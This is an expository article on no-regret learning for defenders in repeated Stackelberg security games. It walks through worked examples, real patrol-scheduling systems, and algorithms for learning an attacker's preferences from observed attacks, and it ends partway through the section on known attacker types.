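# No-regret online learning for defenders in repeated security games

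## What is a repeated security game, and what does "no regret" mean in it?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards to protect all her targets at once, and an attacker, who picks one target to strike. The defender places the guards at random, with probabilities she chooses. The attacker watches long enough to work out the probabilities, then strikes where he expects to gain most. In a repeated security game this happens many times, against one attacker or a series of different ones, and the defender can change the probabilities each round based on the attacks so far. No-regret learning, a branch of machine learning theory, provides rules for doing this. Over many rounds, a defender who follows a no-regret rule does almost as well per round as if she had used, from the start, the single set of probabilities that turned out to be best.

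Researchers built these models for airports, flights and harbours. The operator of an AI model faces a similar choice when it decides which checks to run on which requests, and it can learn from a log of past attempts at misuse.

A security game takes its order of moves from the Stackelberg game in economics, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment before responding. The defender is the leader. *Commitment Without Regrets*, by Balcan, Blum and colleagues, traces this order to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published a model of competing firms in 1934.

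### A single round

Number the targets from 1 to n. The defender's coverage is a vector p with one entry per target, where p_i is the probability that a guard protects target i when the attack comes. Her commitment is the coverage she fixes before the attacker moves. Each target carries four payoffs: what the defender gets and what the attacker gets if the struck target turns out to be covered, and what each gets if it does not. If u_c(i) and u_u(i) stand for one player's covered and uncovered payoffs at target i, that player's expected payoff from an attack there is

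U(i, p) = u_c(i) p_i + u_u(i) (1 − p_i).

U_d is the formula with the defender's payoffs, and U_a is the same formula with the attacker's. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia set out the model in this form in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*. It greatly simplifies the problem by assuming that the payoffs depend only on the attacked target and whether it was guarded. If the attacker hits Terminal 1 of an airport, the damage is the same whether the guard was at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. The defender's choice among an enormous number of possible rosters can therefore be summarized by n probabilities, one per target.

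Not every vector of probabilities is feasible. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues describe a single air marshal who can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. He cannot cover flights 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each without also covering flight 2.

The attacker's best response to p, written b(p), is the target i with the highest U_a(i, p). Randomising helps because he knows the probabilities but not where the guard is that day. If the timetable were fixed, he could learn the gaps and exploit them.

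A small example shows all of this at work. One guard protects two targets and stands at target 1 with probability p, so the coverage is (p, 1 − p). The attacker gains 2 if he strikes target 1 unguarded, 1 if he strikes target 2 unguarded, and nothing if he runs into the guard. His expected payoff is 2(1 − p) at target 1 and p at target 2. The two are equal at p = 2/3. Below that point he strikes target 1, and above it target 2. The defender loses 1 whenever he strikes an unguarded target and loses nothing otherwise. (Blum and colleagues use the same attacker, but in their game the defender's loss at target 1 is some large number L.)

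Her expected loss is therefore 1 − p when p is below 2/3, and p when it is above. As p increases from 0, the loss falls from 1 towards 1/3, jumps to 2/3 when p reaches 2/3, and then rises back to 1. Her best commitment is just below 2/3, where her expected loss is about 1/3 per round.

The "just below" is needed because at exactly 2/3 the attacker does not care which target he strikes. Ordóñez and colleagues follow the usual convention that he then picks the target the defender prefers, partly because she can generally get almost the same result by shifting the coverage a little. Balcan and colleagues let each attacker break ties in any consistent way. A best commitment may then exist only as a limit that the defender can approach as closely as she likes.

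With an even split, p = 1/2, she would lose 1/2 per round. Guarding the target he prefers more often, but not so often that he switches to the other, reduces her loss by 1/6. But she can only do this if she knows that target 1 is worth 2 to him. Suppose she believes it is worth 2 and commits to p = 0.66, but it is really worth 1.5. His switching point is then 0.6, so he attacks target 2, and she loses 0.66 per round instead of the 0.34 she expected. Underestimating the value does less harm. If target 1 is worth 3 to him, he switches at 0.75, and she still loses 0.34 when she could have reduced her loss to about 0.25.

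### Where agencies used the model, and what they had to guess

Several American agencies have used games of this kind to schedule real patrols. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, the earliest of the three best-documented systems. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November 2007 to assign dog units to the terminals. Before that, they had opened checkpoints one day and closed them the next, a pattern that any patient observer could learn. In October 2009, the Federal Air Marshal Service began a pilot of a second program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, by Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), reports that the US Coast Guard has used a third, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April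 2011.

In each case somebody had to write down what the attackers wanted. At Los Angeles, experts supplied formulas that turned passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity value of an attack into payoffs. For the air marshals, the number of payoffs was a problem, because one week of a test run had 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, or 10,284 in total. Ordóñez and colleagues cut that to 114 by asking about attributes of flights rather than individual flights. This made the job feasible but did not make the answers more accurate. Even with such shortcuts, Pita, Bellamane and colleagues found in *Security Applications* that building a game model was very labour-intensive.

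In Boston, a contracted firm of risk analysts valued the targets by economic damage and loss of life, which are harms to the defender. As a first step, Shieh and colleagues avoided estimating the attacker's payoffs separately by treating the game as zero-sum, so that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. In the two-target example, this amounts to assuming that the attacker values both targets at 1, and it leads to the even split. The choice is cautious because the defender then loses at most 1/2 per round whatever the attacker wants, but she could lose 1/6 less if she knew his payoffs better.

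A simulation for Los Angeles gives some evidence of how much the weighting helps when the payoffs are right. Three dog units placed by ARMOR scored better than six placed uniformly at random (1.37 against −1.47 on a Friday, in the model's units of payoff). But the researchers scored the schedules with the same payoffs that ARMOR used to compute its own, so an error in those payoffs would not show up in the comparison. Balcan and colleagues call the need to know the attacker's payoffs arguably the model's most severe limitation, and they propose letting the defender learn from the attacks instead.

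### Repeating the game

Defenders learn from attacks, and terrorist attacks on airports are rare. De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that poaching and illegal fishing provide far more data because rangers face many adversaries who attack repeatedly, but that these adversaries put little effort into surveillance before each attack. An exact best response is therefore a doubtful assumption in the setting with the most data. Shieh and colleagues had already dropped this assumption for Boston, using a model in which the attacker picks better targets more often but not always. Most of the learning theory keeps the assumption because it makes each attack more informative. Under it, a strike on target 2 proves that the attacker expected to gain at least as much there as anywhere else.

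The repeated game runs for T rounds. In round t, the defender commits to a coverage p_t, an attacker observes it and strikes his best response b_t(p_t), and both collect their payoffs. In the simplest version, the same unknown attacker comes every round, and the defender has to learn his preferences from where he strikes. In the version that Balcan and colleagues study, each attacker belongs to one of k types, where a type is a set of attacker payoffs. The defender knows the payoffs of every type but not which type will come in each round, and the order may be the worst possible for her. Each attacker is also myopic, meaning that he maximizes his payoff in the present round and ignores what the defender may learn from his attack.

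How well the defender can learn depends heavily on what she observes after each attack. Under type feedback, she learns which type of attacker struck, for example because the police arrest and identify him. Under attack-only feedback, she sees only which target he struck. Papers often call these two cases full information and partial information.

Adding a second attacker type to the example shows the difference between them. This type gains 1 at either target if it is unguarded, so he switches at p = 1/2, whereas the first type switches at 2/3. If the defender plays p = 0.6, the first type strikes target 1 and the second strikes target 2, so she can identify the type from the attack. If she plays p = 0.4, both strike target 1 and she cannot tell them apart. Type feedback would reveal the type at any coverage. Since she knows each type's payoffs, she could then also work out what this attacker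 would have done under any other commitment.

### Two ways of counting regret

The theory compares the defender with the best single commitment in hindsight. This is a more modest standard than matching someone who knows each arrival in advance, which no defender can hope to do when attackers come in an arbitrary order. The best single commitment depends only on how often each type of attacker came. Suppose three-quarters of the attackers were of the first type and a quarter of the second. For p between 1/2 and 2/3, the average loss is 3/4 · (1 − p) + 1/4 · p = 3/4 − p/2, so the best fixed commitment is just below 2/3, with an average loss of about 5/12 per round. With the proportions reversed, the average loss is 1/4 + p/2, so the best fixed commitment is p = 1/2, with an average loss of 1/2.

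Stackelberg regret is the total payoff that the defender lost by not playing the best fixed commitment throughout, where each attacker would have responded to that commitment in his own way:

Stackelberg regret = max_p Σ_t U_d(b_t(p), p) − Σ_t U_d(b_t(p_t), p_t).

The first sum is what a fixed coverage p would have earned over all T rounds, with the maximum taken over every feasible p. The second is what the defender actually earned. If she randomises among commitments, the second sum is an average over her own random draws. Balcan and colleagues call this quantity simply regret. The longer name keeps it apart from external regret, the standard notion in online learning, which takes the attacks as they happened. With i_t for the target struck in round t,

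External regret = max_p Σ_t U_d(i_t, p) − Σ_t U_d(i_t, p_t).

The difference is that Stackelberg regret lets the attacks change with the commitment under comparison, while external regret holds them fixed.

Suppose the defender in the example faces only the first type and plays the even split throughout. The attacker strikes target 1 every time, and she loses T/2 in total. With a commitment just below 2/3, she would have lost about T/3, so her Stackelberg regret is about T/6. External regret compares her loss with that of a guard who always stands at target 1, where all the recorded attacks fell. That guard would have lost nothing, so her external regret is T/2.

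An algorithm is no-regret, in either sense, if its total regret grows more slowly than T. Total regret can still grow without limit, but regret per round tends to zero. For example, if a defender's total regret is √T, it is 100 units after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 units after a million, while her regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The guarantee is relative to the benchmark, so if every fixed commitment does badly against the attackers she faced, a no-regret defender may do just as badly.

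### Multiplicative weights

James Hannan found the first no-regret algorithm in 1957, before such algorithms were used in security games, and researchers in the 1990s found ones that can handle very large numbers of actions. Blum and colleagues present polynomial weights, an algorithm from the multiplicative-weights family. A learner has N actions to choose from. In each round t, every action j has a loss ℓ_t(j) between 0 and 1. An adversary may set these losses knowing the learner's probability of choosing each action, but not which action she will draw. The learner fixes a small number ε and proceeds as follows.

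1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. When the losses come in, multiply the weight of each action j by 1 − ε ℓ_t(j), then return to step 2.

If ε = 0.1 and an action incurs a loss of 1 in each of fifty successive rounds, its weight falls to about 0.005, and the learner hardly ever draws it again.

The proof compares two quantities. One is the total weight W, which starts at N. In each round W shrinks by the factor 1 − ε times the learner's expected loss in that round, so if she loses a lot, W becomes very small. The other is the weight of the best single action, which shrinks only by that action's own modest losses. W can never be smaller than the weight of one of its parts, and this puts a ceiling on how much the learner can have lost. Worked through, for ε up to 1/2, the argument gives

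learner's total loss ≤ (1 + ε) · (total loss of the best action) + (ln N)/ε.

The best action loses at most T, so the regret is at most εT + (ln N)/ε. Setting ε = √((ln N)/T) balances the two terms and gives a bound of 2√(T ln N), which is of order √(T log N). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 300, or 0.03 per round. With a million rounds, it falls to about 0.003 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, going from ten actions to a thousand raises it only from about 300 to about 525.

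The defender's actions are commitments. The losses she enters in step 3 determine which kind of regret the rule controls. If she enters, for each commitment, the loss she would have suffered after the attacker responded to it, the rule controls Stackelberg regret. She can calculate these losses under type feedback, but under attack-only feedback she cannot do so directly and must use estimates instead.

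The rule has the defender draw one commitment from a weighted set, so she seems to randomise twice. Balcan and colleagues warn that playing the average of the commitments instead would change the game, because the attacker responds to the commitment he sees. In the example, suppose she plays p = 0.5 or p = 0.8 with equal probability. Against the first attacker type she loses 0.5 or 0.8, which averages 0.65 per round. If she played the average commitment, p = 0.65, she would lose only 0.35.

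The defender cannot run the algorithm directly on a security game, for two reasons. First, she has infinitely many possible commitments, since p can be any number between 0 and 1 even with two targets, and a bound that contains log N is useless when N is infinite. Second, other online-learning methods can handle infinite sets of actions, but only if the loss is linear, or convex with some restrictions. Her loss is neither, and it is not even continuous, because her payoff jumps wherever the attacker switches targets. In the example, moving p from 0.66 to 0.67 raises her loss from 0.34 to 0.67. A defender who starts at p = 1/2 and keeps moving in whatever direction lowers her loss will raise p until the attacker switches targets and her loss jumps.

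She might instead consider only commitments on an evenly spaced grid. That works in the example, where some grid point always lies slightly below 2/3. With more targets and several attacker types it can fail, because the only good commitments may lie between grid points. Balcan and colleagues took their finite list of commitments from the corners of the regions within which no attacker type changes its target.

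## How many attacks must be observed to learn one attacker's preferences?

In the two-target example, with one guard and an attacker who gains 2 at target 1 and 1 at target 2, a defender who doesn't know these gains can find the attacker's switching point by bisection. The same myopic attacker comes every round, and she sees only where he strikes. At p = 0.5 he strikes target 1, so the switching point is at least 0.5. At p = 0.75 he strikes target 2, so it is at most 0.75. At p = 0.625 he strikes target 1, so it is at least 0.625. Each attack halves the remaining interval, and ten attacks locate the switching point to within 1/1024.

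The defender never learns the attacker's payoffs, since an attacker who gains 20 and 10 would strike in the same places, but she only needs to know where he switches. If she plays the lower end of her interval from then on, she loses at most 1/1024 per round more than she would with the best commitment. In a game of a million rounds, she could use twenty attacks for bisection and keep her total regret below 15. The multiplicative-weights bound for the same number of rounds and ten actions was about 3,000, so a single attacker who never changes is much easier to play against than an arbitrary sequence of losses.

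A method's query complexity, or sample complexity, is the number of queries it needs in the worst case. Researchers usually assume that each of the attacker's payoffs can be written in L bits. The switching point is then a fraction with a limited denominator, so bisection can find it exactly. For example, two different fractions with denominators up to 32 are at least 1/992 apart, so an interval of width 1/1024 can contain only one of them, here 2/3. The number of bisection steps grows in proportion to L.

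### Reconstructing the boundaries

With n targets, a coverage is a point in n-dimensional space, so the defender can no longer bisect a single number. The attacker's payoffs divide the feasible coverages into best-response regions, at most one per target. On the boundary between the regions of targets i and j, attacking either target gives him the same payoff. Because his payoffs are linear in the coverage, the boundaries are flat (hyperplanes) and each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

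A defender who knew the boundaries could solve one linear program per region to find the coverage that gives her the highest payoff while the attacker still prefers that region's target. She would then use the best of the n solutions. Without the attacker's payoffs, she cannot write down the constraints of these programs.

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gives a method for recovering the constraints from the attacker's responses. The method applies to any Stackelberg game, with the follower's actions taking the place of a security game's targets.

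1. Play random commitments until each region has produced an attack.
2. Keep an overestimate of every region, starting with the whole space of commitments.
3. While two overestimates overlap, play a commitment from the overlap. The attack can match at most one of the two targets. Bisect the line from this commitment to a known point in the region of a target that he did not strike. This leads to a point on a boundary that the defender had not yet found.
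4. Draw a tiny simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) around that point, and bisect between corners that draw different attacks. This gives enough points to fix the whole hyperplane. Trim the overestimates along it and return to step 3.

Step 3 starts from the overlap because a third region might lie between known points in two others. If the defender simply bisected between those points, she could keep finding boundaries she already had.

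If the leader has d pure strategies and the follower has k actions, the method takes O((k log k)/v + dk²L) queries, where v is the share of the whole space that the smallest region occupies and O(·) omits a constant factor. In a security game, d is the number of possible rosters. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, point out that this number is exponential even in very simple games. If each of twenty guards can take one of two posts, there are 40 targets and more than a million rosters.

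The 1/v is also a problem, because random play finds small regions slowly. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game values target 1 at 1,000 and target 2 at 1. He switches targets at p = 1000/1001, so a random p draws an attack on target 2 only about once in a thousand tries.

### Searching inside a region

Blum and colleagues solved both problems by working with the n coverage probabilities instead of the rosters, and without reconstructing the boundaries. They use each attack only to check whether the defender's strategy p is in region i, which is true exactly when the attacker responds to p by striking target i.

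Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in 2006 that such membership answers are enough to maximise a linear function over a convex region, given a starting point well inside it. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the region. At each step it draws a random line through the current point and moves to a random place on the part of the line inside the region, favouring places with a higher payoff. The algorithm gradually lowers a "temperature", which strengthens this preference, so the walk moves almost freely at first and later settles near the best point. In n dimensions this takes about n^4.5 answers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

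The walk needs a starting point in each region. To find these points, Blum and colleagues have the defender optimise only over the targets that the attacker has struck so far and leave the others almost uncovered. If he strikes a new target along the way, she has a point in a new region and restarts with that target included. She can stop if she reaches the best commitment for the known targets and he still does not attack a new one. He has passed over the remaining targets when they were most exposed, so she cannot gain by guarding them. In the 1,000-to-1 example, she sees an attack on target 1, moves her guard there full-time, and immediately draws an attack on target 2.

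The "almost" in "almost uncovered" is needed because a point where the attacker has only just switched targets may lie on the edge of the new region, and the random walk needs room around its starting point. Blum and colleagues therefore run the search inside a slightly shrunken copy of the feasible set, and move to a slightly larger copy each time a new target appears. A point on the edge of a region in the smaller copy can then be shifted a little to lie inside that region in the larger one.

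The defender restarts at most n times, optimises over at most n regions each time, and makes about n^4.5 queries for each region. Multiplying these gives the n^6.5 in the full bound, O(n^6.5 (log(n/(εδ)) + L)), where ε is how far the final commitment may fall short of the optimum and δ is the probability that the method fails. The bound is polynomial, but doubling the number of targets multiplies it by about 90. Blum and colleagues concede that learning from attacks may be questionable when the attacker is a terrorist, but they think it perfectly reasonable for routine operations, such as those against smugglers.

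Their theorem requires every non-empty region to contain a ball of radius 1/2^L. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If an attack on any target except target 1 would be very harmful, and the attacker strikes target 1 only under one exact coverage, then a best commitment exists but the defender has no realistic chance of finding it. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) makes the general point that a leader who knows the whole game can compute her best commitment in polynomial time, but one who must learn it from best responses needs additional assumptions.

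### Testing for hidden targets with one query

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, went back to reconstructing the boundaries, but with far fewer observed attacks. Their algorithm keeps an overestimate of each target's region, bounded by the hyperplanes found so far, and an underestimate, built from coverages known to lie in it. It stops when the two coincide for every target.

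The region of some target not yet attacked may lie inside the overestimate for target i. In a security game, the defender can test for this with one query. She picks a coverage in the overestimate with the highest possible p_i, then sets the coverage of every unattacked target to zero. Target i is now as unattractive to the attacker as it can be anywhere in the overestimate, and the unattacked targets are as attractive as they can be. If he still attacks target i, no unattacked target's region includes any part of the overestimate, and region i is complete. If he attacks elsewhere, she has discovered a new target.

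The defender needs at most about 2n of these tests. Most of the queries are used to locate boundaries. There are up to about n² boundaries, and each takes about nL queries to locate, so the total is O(n³L). Doubling the number of targets now multiplies the bound by 8 instead of 90.

### Clinch: one search instead of n

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) presents Clinch, an algorithm designed for attackers who look ahead. Clinch also needs fewer queries than earlier methods against a myopic attacker. It relies on the fact, which those methods had not used, that in security games the n optimisation problems, one per region, all share a solution.

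To see why, add a third target to the running example, worth 0.5 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. Call an allocation of cover conservative if it covers only targets that are best responses for the attacker, so that no cover is wasted. The attacker's payoff under such an allocation, w, determines the whole allocation. A target worth more than w unguarded gets exactly enough cover to bring his payoff there down to w, and a target worth w or less gets none. With w = 1, target 1 gets 0.5 and the others get nothing. With w = 0.8, the cover is 0.6, 0.2 and 0. With w = 2/3, it is 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which uses all the guard's time.

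The conservative allocations therefore form a single path, along which w falls and the cover on every guarded target rises. Moving along the path always helps the defender, because she has more cover wherever the attacker may strike, the set of targets between which he is indifferent never shrinks, and he breaks ties in her favor. She also loses nothing by staying on the path. Given any optimal commitment, she can remove cover from a target he would not strike until it is as attractive to him as the targets he would strike or has no cover left, and her payoff will not fall.

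So the allocation at the end of the path, x*, is the best for the defender and the worst for the attacker. It does not depend on her payoffs, as long as she always prefers an attacked target to be guarded. It also lies in every non-empty region, because every target he can be induced to attack is tied for his best response there. Target 3's region is empty because it would give him only 0.5, and he can get at least 2/3 elsewhere whatever the defender does.

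Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues had already proved that the defender's optimal strategies minimise the attacker's payoff, but Haghtalab and colleagues know of no earlier use of this result in learning. Minimising the attacker's payoff resembles the zero-sum shortcut that the Coast Guard's analysts took in Boston, but they used the harm to the defender in place of the attacker's payoffs. Clinch minimises the attacker's payoff according to his own preferences, which it has to learn from his attacks.

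Suppose that the defender plays an allocation x and he strikes target y. Since x* gives him the lowest best-response payoff of any allocation,

U_a(y, x*) ≤ max_i U_a(i, x*) ≤ max_i U_a(i, x) = U_a(y, x).

His payoff at a target falls as its cover rises, so x* must put at least as much cover on target y as x did. The defender can discard every allocation with less cover there. In optimisation this is called a cutting-plane step, because one flat cut removes part of the remaining search space. She learns more from an attack this way than from a membership answer, which shows only whether one point lies in one region.

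Clinch places each cut by playing the centroid, or centre of gravity, of the remaining allocations. Branko Grünbaum proved that a cut through the centroid of a convex region removes at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its volume.

In the three-target example, the first query is the centroid (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The attacker strikes target 1, so x* puts at least 0.25 there. This leaves 0.75 of the guard's time to assign, and the next centroid adds a quarter of that to each target's lower bound, giving (0.44, 0.19, 0.19). He strikes target 1 again, so the lower bound for target 1 rises to 0.44. The third query is (0.58, 0.14, 0.14). He would gain 0.84 at target 1 and 0.86 at target 2, so he strikes target 2, and its lower bound becomes 0.14.

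Each attack settles a quarter of the time still unassigned, whichever target he strikes. After 25 attacks, less than 1/1000 of the time is unassigned, and the defender knows every entry of x* to within that amount. With one guard and n targets, each attack settles 1/(n + 1) of the remainder, so she needs about (n + 1) ln(1/δ) attacks to reach an accuracy of δ. For 100 targets and an accuracy of 1/1000, this is about 700 attacks. Doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the number of attacks needed.

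When guards follow schedules that cover several targets, the set of remaining allocations can have a more complicated shape. If there is almost no room left to raise the cover on some target, Clinch fixes that target's cover and continues in one dimension fewer. At the end it runs a bisection for each target to remove wasted cover. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that O(n log(Cn/δ)) queries suffice in general, where C limits how steep or shallow the attacker's payoffs can be as functions of cover. With payoffs of L bits, log C is about L, so for moderate accuracy the number of queries is close to nL. Finding the exact optimum takes O(n²L) queries, down from the earlier O(n³L).

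No method can do much better. An attack on one of n targets gives the defender at most log₂ n bits. If she can cover every target independently, specifying x* to within δ takes about n log₂(1/δ) bits. For 100 targets and an accuracy of 1/1000, that is about 1,000 bits. Each attack provides at most 6.6 bits, so she needs at least 150 attacks.

A defender who uses Clinch must deal with ties before she exploits what she has learned. At x* the attacker is indifferent between several targets, and a small error could lead him to attack one that is bad for her. She therefore slightly reduces the cover on the target she most wants him to attack, just as she stayed below 2/3 in the two-target game. Her total regret against a myopic attacker then grows in proportion to n log T, apart from terms that depend on the shape of his payoffs.

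### Why security games are easier than other Stackelberg games

Without the special structure of a security game, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Peng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the leader has m actions and the follower has m + 2. One of the follower's actions is worth far more to the leader than the rest. The follower chooses it only if the leader spreads nearly all her probability, almost evenly, over one particular set of m/2 of her actions, and she does not know which set. No commitment works for two different sets, so each query can test only one. With 20 leader actions there are 184,756 possible sets, and with 40 there are about 138 billion.

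A security game avoids this because the attacker's payoff at a target depends only on that target's own coverage and falls as the coverage rises, and because the defender can leave any target uncovered. If she has not seen him strike a target, she knows to try leaving it uncovered, since he will strike it then if he ever does. In the hard game, the appeal of the hidden action depends jointly on half of the leader's actions, and the follower's other responses do not indicate which half.

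So the assumption that lets us describe rosters with n probabilities also makes fast learning possible. These guarantees don't apply if the difficulty of attacking one target depends on how the defender covers the others, although a particular game may still be easy to learn.

In *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024), Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues return to general Stackelberg games and find several gaps in the algorithm of Peng and colleagues. The algorithm assumes that it can choose the follower's action whenever he is indifferent, which a real leader cannot do. It also excludes games in which boundaries coincide or too many of them meet at a point, and it requires every non-empty region to have a minimum volume. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct a game that satisfies all these conditions but on which the algorithm still fails. In this game, one end of a bisection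 lies on the edge of one region and the rest of the line lies inside another, so the search ends where it started.

The algorithm also has a less obvious problem with precision, because it draws random commitments without limiting how many digits they have. A commitment may then lie so close to a boundary that bisection needs a number of steps exponential in L to separate the two. Bacchiocchi and colleagues draw from a finite grid instead, which leaves a small probability ζ that an unlucky draw keeps the algorithm from ever finishing. A finer grid makes this less likely but requires more queries.

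They also test the corners of a region by querying points slightly inside it, so that they do not depend on how the follower breaks ties. Their bound, for m leader actions and n follower actions, is of order

n² (m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m+n, m)),

up to logarithmic factors, where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n. This is polynomial if either m or n stays fixed. If both grow together the last term is exponential, as the lower bound says it must be.

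These objections concern the general algorithm, but the version for security games uses the same bisection routine, so the O(n³L) figure probably needs some correction. The objections apply less to Clinch, which works however the attacker breaks ties and tolerates small errors in his responses. It still requires the limit C on his payoffs and a minimum width for each region.

All of these methods assume that the attacker responds to each commitment without regard to earlier rounds. Letchford and colleagues justify this by supposing that a new attacker with the same payoffs arrives every round, or that a single attacker is myopic. An attacker who is also learning responds to the history of play, so the defender may need many rounds just to change the average play he has seen. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli,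 who found games in which the leader can learn her best commitment in polynomially many rounds against one class of learners but needs exponentially many against another. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) addresses the separate difficulties that arise when there are several unknown attacker types.

### The price of exploring

Each query is a real round in which the defender is attacked, and some commitments are much more dangerous to try than others, so the number of queries alone does not measure how much harm the defender risks while learning.

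Marecki, Tesauro and Segal (2012), in *Playing Repeated Stackelberg Games with Unknown Opponents*, include these losses in the problem. The defender knows the possible attacker types and the probability of each. One type is drawn at random at the start, and she faces an attacker of that type in all T rounds. She aims to maximize her expected total payoff, whether or not she learns his type.

Blum and colleagues illustrate this in their survey chapter with the two types from the running example, who switch at 2/3 and 1/2 and are equally likely. The defender still loses 1 if the attacker hits target 2 unguarded, but she now loses a very large amount H if he hits target 1 unguarded. Playing p = 0.6 once would reveal his type, as before, but if he is the first type, her expected loss is 0.4H. Any query that reveals his type must have p below 2/3, where the first type attacks target 1 and her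 expected loss is at least H/3.

Alternatively, she can play p = 2/3 in every round. With ties broken in her favor, both types strike target 2, and she loses 2/3 per round. If he is the second type, she could have lost only 1/2 by playing p = 1/2, so knowing his type would save her 1/6 per round with probability 1/2, or about T/12 in expectation. The revealing query that adds the least to her expected loss is just below 2/3, and it adds about H/6. Exploring therefore lowers her expected loss only if T is more than about 2H. With H = 10,000 and 1,000 rounds, exploring would add about 1,667 to her expected loss and save about 83, so her best policy is to assume he is the worse type and play p = 2/3 throughout.

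If he is the second type, this policy has a Stackelberg regret of T/6. It is still optimal for her because the largest possible loss is bigger than anything she could save in the rounds available. This is consistent with no-regret guarantees, which describe what happens as T grows while the payoffs stay fixed. The theorems usually scale payoffs to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, and a small regret on that scale can be a very large loss in the original units.

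The order of the queries matters as well. Suppose the defender knows nothing about the attacker, who is of the first type, and bisects as before. Five of her ten queries draw an attack on target 1, for a total expected loss of about 1.9H. If she instead starts at p = 1 and lowers it by 0.01 at a time, she needs 35 queries and gets a less accurate answer, but only the last query draws an attack on target 1, for an expected loss of 0.34H. So when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the method with the fewest queries can easily be the wrong choice.

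Marecki and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to compute good policies for games too large to work out by hand. The program first reduces the possible commitments to a finite list. It then simulates the repeated game many times and builds a tree in which each node is a history of commitments and attacks. At the start of each simulation, it draws an attacker type according to the known probabilities and uses that type's payoffs to compute every response. At each node, it chooses the commitment with the highest sum of its average payoff so far and a bonus that is larger for commitments tried less often. When it reaches a history not yet in the tree, it adds a node, finishes the game with random play, and updates the averages at the nodes it passed through.

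The probability that the program recommends the wrong opening commitment tends to zero as the number of simulated games grows. This guarantee concerns computing time and does not limit the number of real attacks the defender must face. Blum and colleagues report that the method worked well for longer games in simulation. It worked less well when the number of listed commitments multiplied by the number of targets was large, though extra heuristics gave encouraging results. It also requires much more prior knowledge than Clinch, since the defender must know each attacker type's payoffs and probability before the first attack.

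## How well can a defender do against a changing sequence of known attacker types?

A defender who faces the same unknown attacker every round doesn't know what he wants, but she can find the points at which he switches targets and then stop learning. If the attacker may change each round, she can never stop, because one attack may reveal nothing about who attacks next. In the model of Balcan and colleagues, she knows the k possible attacker types and what each one wants, but an adversary chooses which type attacks each round.

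The defender needs some way to obtain the list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues mention an idea from Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala for attackers who arrive at random from a known distribution. The defender runs the single-attacker method once for each type, repeating each query until an attacker of that type has responded to it. She must be able to tell the types apart, and learning about a rare type takes a long time. If she can't use this method, she depends on experts, as the police did at Los Angeles.

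### Why only the corners matter

Call the two attackers in the running example type A, who switches targets at p = 2/3, and type B, who switches at p = 1/2. Suppose type A makes up a share q of the attacks. Below p = 1/2 both types strike target 1, and the defender's average loss is 1 − p. Above p = 2/3 both strike target 2, and she loses p. In between, type A strikes target 1 and type B strikes target 2, so her average loss is

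q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

The loss is linear on each of these three stretches, so it is lowest at an end, and only 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 need to be considered. At 0 and 1 she loses 1 every time. At p = 1/2 she loses 1/2 whatever the mix of attackers, and just below 2/3 she loses 2/3 − q/3, which is less than 1/2 exactly when q is above 1/2. Since p = 0.6 lies between these two points, no mix makes it better than both. The best fixed commitment is therefore 1/2 when type A makes up at most half the attacks, and just below 2/3 when it makes up more.

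The same reasoning works with any number of targets and types.

1. For each type, divide the feasible coverages into best-response regions.
2. Lay the k divisions on top of each other. Within each of the resulting pieces, every type has one fixed target. The pieces are convex and have flat sides, because each is an intersection of regions with those properties.
3. Take one piece and count how often the attackers would strike each target over the T rounds. If c_i is the count for target i, the defender's total payoff is the sum of c_i U_d(i, p) over all targets. The counts stay the same throughout the piece, so this total is linear in p.
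4. A linear function on such a piece is highest at a corner. The best fixed commitment is therefore a corner of some piece.

The order of the attackers affects which corner is best but not where the corners are, so the defender can list all the corners before the first round.

Some corners, such as the one at 2/3, are good only if she approaches them from one side. Balcan and colleagues replace each of these with a point inside the piece, at most ε away. With payoffs between −1 and 1, this lowers her payoff by at most 2ε per round. If ε is about 1/√T, the total loss is of order √T, which is no larger than the regret she will have anyway.

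With three targets, two types and one guard who is always on duty and can go anywhere, the feasible coverages form a triangle. Each type adds up to three lines along which it is indifferent between two targets. Every corner lies where two of these six lines or the triangle's three sides cross, so there are at most 36 corners. In the general game, Balcan and colleagues allow for up to 2^n further boundaries from the rules about which targets the guards can cover together. Their count of corners is of order (2^n + kn²)^n n^k. This number is huge, but the regret of multiplicative weights depends only on its logarithm, which is at most of order n²k log nk.

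### When the defender learns who struck

Under type feedback, the defender can now run multiplicative weights with the corners as her actions, since she can work out what each of them would have lost her. With N corners, the O(√(T log N)) bound becomes

O(√(T n²k log nk)).

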